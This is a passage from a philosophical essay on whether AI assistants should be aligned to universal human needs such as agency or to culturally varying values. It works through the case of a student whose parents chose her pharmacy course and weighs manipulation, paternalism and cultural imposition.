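So we should be sceptical of claims that a model has American values. But that doesn't mean any model is neutral. If a student mentions that her parents chose her course, an assistant either asks how she feels about it or doesn't, and each response will seem natural in some families and odd in others.

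Perhaps different communities should have different assistants. Laukkonen and colleagues favour a version of this, in which developers build models that are as broadly acceptable as possible, communities can then adapt them, and there are many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to align with the Communist Party's "core socialist values". One of their reasons is that cultures disagree about agency. Laukkonen and colleagues include the ability to exercise agency among the values that recur across many cultures, but they also write that individual agency and free thinking "are explicitly denounced by some cultures".

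That last observation is about endorsement, so it isn't evidence that anybody can do without agency. It does raise a fair question about who is entitled to decide. Having many centres of decision only partly answers it, because somebody has to speak for each community. If parents can adapt the family's assistant, they might set it to praise pharmacy and never mention music. If only the user can adapt it, critics will say the design favours the individual over the family. Some rule must settle who may change the settings and whether a user can switch to another assistant, and the rule won't protect anyone if each community can abolish it. Laukkonen and colleagues seem to accept this, since they want to anchor systems to values that at least don't rule out liberty and pluralism. Their proposal therefore still needs a shared standard, though a smaller one.

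But the standard doesn't have to come from human needs. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that we should look for a fair way to choose principles for AI, since people will keep disagreeing about morality. One possibility is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can each accept for their own reasons.

Companies have tried modest versions of this. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited a thousand people to draft principles for a chatbot. The model trained on those principles was less biased on several measures and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some parts where the public disagreed and rejected other suggestions as too risky.

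Surveys like these show what people endorse, which is the right question if the aim is a fair agreement. But an agreement can't replace evidence about needs, because a majority can agree to neglect something a minority needs, and surveys of families about obedience may under-represent obedient daughters. Published documents for AI models also leave questions open. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, issued in January 2026, is about eighty pages long and relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, such documents don't yet settle which dimensions of well-being a model should support, or which traditions should shape its ideas of virtue and meaning.

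### What would a standard based on needs contain?

Gabriel also considered aligning AI to people's objective interests, and gave health, education, autonomy and social relationships as examples. He thought this had advantages over aligning it to preferences, because an AI system that served people's interests wouldn't help them harm themselves and would be less likely to harm others. But he didn't endorse aligning AI to interests alone. He wrote that stealing may be in a person's interest even though they aren't entitled to steal, and that a society might benefit from punishing an innocent scapegoat.

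In *Alignment to What?*, hagen b replies that Gabriel retreated from the right answer. On this view, the examples count only against maximising some people's interests at the expense of others'. A thief acts against human well-being by stealing. Using an innocent person as a mere means is contrary to the good of persons as such, so it is ruled out before anyone weighs harms and benefits.

The reply draws on the natural law tradition of Thomas Aquinas, in which the standards for a thing come from what it is. A triangle ought to have three sides whatever anyone prefers, and a heart that doesn't circulate blood is defective. In the discussion below the essay, hagen b says that a capacity for self-direction is good for humans in the same way, not as an arbitrary cultural preference.

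This is close to Philippa Foot's argument and has some of the same difficulties. Unlike a triangle's three sides, a human being's need for self-direction doesn't follow from any agreed definition. hagen b accepts that we have to discover such things through fields such as psychology and biology. If so, the claim about self-direction can't be settled until that research is done, and the research has got much further with health. The claim about the thief is even harder to support this way, because he may be healthy, cheerful and surrounded by friends, and no study of how well he functions would show what is wrong with stealing. hagen b promises to defend the step from human nature to morality in the second part of the series.

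Gabriel therefore seems right that AI systems can't be aligned to needs alone, but needs can still be part of the target. Deriving a duty from a need always requires a further premise, but "She needs this, so the company shouldn't sell her something that damages it" requires only a weak one, which few moral traditions would reject.

In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Hou and Green (2023) try to find a standard that nobody can coherently reject. They start from what humanity needs to continue existing and arrive at five values: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. They argue that if people chose the opposite of any of these, humans would die out and nobody would be left to value anything.

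Like Gewirth's argument, this one is fairly secure because it requires so little. Hou and Green say that the values apply to groups, so not every individual has to have children or live in society all the time. They also require only that people's beliefs be true enough to live by and pass on. A village in which the elders do all the thinking could satisfy all five values for centuries. Education and truth imply that *somebody* must be able to learn and correct mistakes, which fits the argument from fallibility, but individual agency isn't one of the five values. These values would give an AI system good reason not to help anyone build a bioweapon, but they wouldn't determine whether a daughter should choose her own profession, since humanity has survived even though many people had their careers chosen for them.

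In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley thinks AI systems need a definition of "human values" to learn them, and he proposes one based on evolutionary psychology as an alternative to Yudkowsky's. Roughly, human values are those that most people share because they share evolved moral intuitions. The definition doesn't cover values on which people disagree, but it can include values that depend on circumstances. If people everywhere come to care more about social cohesion and less about individual freedom when they grow up in danger, that pattern could itself be part of human nature.

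The last idea is helpful because it allows for cultural differences within a shared psychology. But evolved intuitions are evidence of what people tend to have and value, not of what they need. Most people everywhere like sugar, for example, but nobody needs to eat it. Some widespread intuitions are also bad, so a developer would still have to decide which ones to build into an AI system.

Kirk and colleagues rely on SDT, which has far more cross-cultural evidence than any of these proposals. They ask whether a relationship with an AI system satisfies or undermines the theory's three needs. For example, a system that does everything for its user may give her what she wants now while her skills decline.

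However, the evidence doesn't quite support their use of it. They describe autonomy as the ability to make choices that are authentically one's own "rather than brought about through the agency of another". The pharmacist's parents brought about her choice, so she seems to lack autonomy by this definition. But the large cross-cultural studies use SDT's usual definition, by which she is autonomous if she endorses her career.

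Laukkonen and colleagues come close to the same mistake. They suggest measuring success partly by whether an assistant helps people do a task while building the skills to do it independently later, or at least to supervise it expertly. That is a sensible aim for someone learning to write essays. As a general measure of flourishing, it would count against a woman who is happy to leave her accounts to her brother for the rest of her life. Developers who want a standard that isn't tied to one culture need to check that they haven't replaced a need for agency with a preference for independence.

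### Can an assistant advise people without manipulating them?

Knowing that people in every culture need agency would be of limited use to developers if they couldn't tell when a system was respecting it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes doubts that they can. Nearly every proposal to protect people's agency relies on a distinction between manipulating someone and giving her good advice, which may rightly change her goals. Byrnes thinks nobody has found a principled way to draw that distinction.

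Byrnes suggests that we ordinarily draw the distinction by asking where an action ultimately came from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the result back to Bob's will rather than Ahmed's. But this treats the will as a cause that has no causes of its own, which Byrnes thinks doesn't exist. People's deepest desires have causes too, including their biology and what others have told them. The better a system can predict how the daughter will react to each thing it might say, the less sense it makes to ask whether her decision came from her or from the system. Byrnes adds that the intuitions behind the distinction are somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture.

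Byrnes goes through several possible repairs:

- *Compare what she wants with what she would have wanted if the system had done nothing.* This counts against the system even when it tells her something true and useful, such as how many pharmacists are out of work.
- *Build a system that doesn't care what she ends up wanting.* Byrnes thinks a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, and what people understand affects what they want.
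- *Ask whether the system moves her towards what she would conclude after unlimited time to reflect.* Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doesn't know how to train a system to aim at it.
- *Rely on people's judgments about which interactions are good.* A system that influences a whole society could gradually shift those judgments as well.

This is a serious problem for autonomy in SDT's sense. A skilfully manipulated person will endorse what she does, so she will score as autonomous on a questionnaire about endorsement. It is less of a problem for agency, because forming aims and acting on them doesn't require a will without causes. Mahmood's pianist can do both better because a teacher shaped what she wants.

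Openness to correction may help too, as a test of whether the user can still find out that the advice was wrong, hear from people who disagree with it and change her mind. Lying to her, cutting her off from her friends and making her afraid to leave all fail this test, whether or not her aims are individualistic. The case of Amal, the Egyptian woman who trained herself to feel shy, would probably pass, since she chose the training and discussed it with friends.

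The test can fail, because a clever enough system could lead a person to a belief that she *could* revise but never will. Byrnes writes about future systems far more capable than people, and he explicitly makes no comment on language models like those behind today's chatbots. A rough distinction may be adequate for an assistant that mostly answers questions about university courses but dangerously weak for a system that can predict people much better than they can predict themselves.

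### How much evidence is enough?

The evidence developers need depends on what they want a system to do. The argument's last step, that invariance must be shown before it can guide a target, is therefore too strong.

Let *p* be the chance that a particular young woman needs to be able to form her own aims. If an assistant encourages her to form them and she doesn't need to, it does an amount of harm *c*, perhaps by causing a row with her parents. If it doesn't encourage her and she does need to, she suffers an amount of harm *h*. Assuming that the encouragement would work, it does less harm on average than silence when

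p × h > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + h)

Suppose *h* is 9. Asking her once what she hopes to get out of pharmacy might have a *c* of 1, so it would be worth doing if there were more than a 10% chance that she needed it. Urging her to defy her parents might have a *c* of 9, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Refusing to help with her application until she proved that the choice was hers might have a *c* of 36, which would raise it to 80%. The numbers are invented, and people from different cultures would disagree about the size of both harms. But most of them could probably agree that asking her a question is less risky than refusing to help her.

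Developers should be more cautious than this calculation suggests, because an assistant that misjudges what students need will make the same mistake with all the million students it talks to. A thousand school counsellors who misjudged their students' needs would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out. This difference seems a better reason for having many decision-makers than the fact that some cultures denounce agency.

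Assuming that needs vary between cultures is risky too. Suppose an assistant helps a girl in Toronto work out what she wants but tells a girl in Hyderabad to trust her parents. If both need to learn to set their own aims, the assistant has failed the girl in Hyderabad because of where she lives.

### What should an assistant tell the daughter?

Imagine that the pharmacist is 17 again and asks an assistant about the course her parents have chosen. What it should do depends partly on which capacities people need:

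| | Everyone needs agency, but its form varies | The need for agency varies | Only openness to correction is needed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| *She wants help with her application* | Help, and ask what she hopes to get out of the course | Help, and ask about her aims only if people around her need to set their own | Help, and correct any false beliefs about the job |
| *She hates the idea but has told nobody* | Help her work out what she wants and how to pursue it, perhaps through an aunt | Encourage her to decide for herself in some places, and to adjust in others | Help her tell her parents, and leave the decision to the family |
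| *She is content and has never formed an aim of her own* | Gently encourage her to practise on smaller decisions | Leave her alone, unless she is likely to move somewhere that expects more of her | Leave her alone, but make sure someone would notice if pharmacy went badly |

In the first row, the assistant helps her in every case. On all of these views, it also shouldn't flatter her, lie to her or frighten her. Much of what a decent assistant would do for her doesn't depend on settling the dispute.

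The answers differ in the bottom row. If agency is a universal need, her contentment isn't enough, and the assistant has some reason to help her develop it even though she hasn't asked for it. That help would be a pointless intrusion if people where she lives do perfectly well without agency.

The middle column is the hardest to put into practice because the assistant would have to know what her surroundings demand. Her country is a poor guide, and guessing from her name or language would often mean relying on a stereotype. The assistant could ask her, but she would need some agency to describe her situation and say what she wants from it.

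The right-hand column is appealing because it is the least intrusive. An assistant could follow it without any opinion about whether children or parents should choose careers. It would tell the family that local pharmacies are closing and help the daughter find a respectful way to say that she is miserable. It should also accept correction itself, for instance when she explains that it has misunderstood her father. But the case for this column rests mainly on the argument from fallibility, which allows the parents to do the correcting. If they listened carefully and then said no, the daughter would get no further help.

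### Paternalism or the imposition of a culture?

Critics could accuse an assistant that protects agency of paternalism if it overrides a person's wishes for her own good, or of imposing a culture if it holds her to a standard from somebody else's way of life. Developers can easily commit one of these faults while avoiding the other. An assistant that always does what the individual user asks isn't paternalistic, but it may bring an individualistic idea of decision-making into families that decide things together. Deferring to local custom avoids imposing a foreign standard, but the assistant may then override the user's wishes.

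Laukkonen and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by distinguishing guidance that people consent to from guidance that experts impose. Someone who wants an assistant that simply follows instructions should be able to have one, and someone else could ask for one that holds her to her long-term goals. This rule works well for an adult who knows what she is choosing, but less well for a 17-year-old whose parents set up the account, or for somebody whose wish for guidance came from months of talking to the assistant. Consent takes some agency, so we can't rely on it to decide what to do for people who may not have enough.

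Treating universal needs as a limit rather than a goal would reduce both worries. An assistant would avoid damaging people's capacity to form aims or correct mistakes, but wouldn't try to increase it uninvited. This also requires less evidence. We would need to know that people like the contented daughter are worse off without the ability to set their own aims to justify teaching it to all of them, but we need to know much less to justify not weakening an ability she already uses and relies on.

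Such a limit would allow very different lives. If Amal asked an assistant to help her become shy, it could suggest verses and exercises, because she chose the goal and could give it up. But if a father asked the assistant to make his daughter too anxious to question him, it should refuse.

Under this limit, the assistant would do little for people who have never had much agency, which is a real loss if the universalists are right. Developers could reduce that loss by making help easy to ask for, much as Nussbaum wants people to have options whether or not they use them. They are also unusually well placed to measure it. With users' informed consent, a company could run a trial in several countries that randomly varies whether its assistant asks people about their own aims, then check on their health, work, families and mood a year later. It should publish the results even if they show that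 asking did no good.
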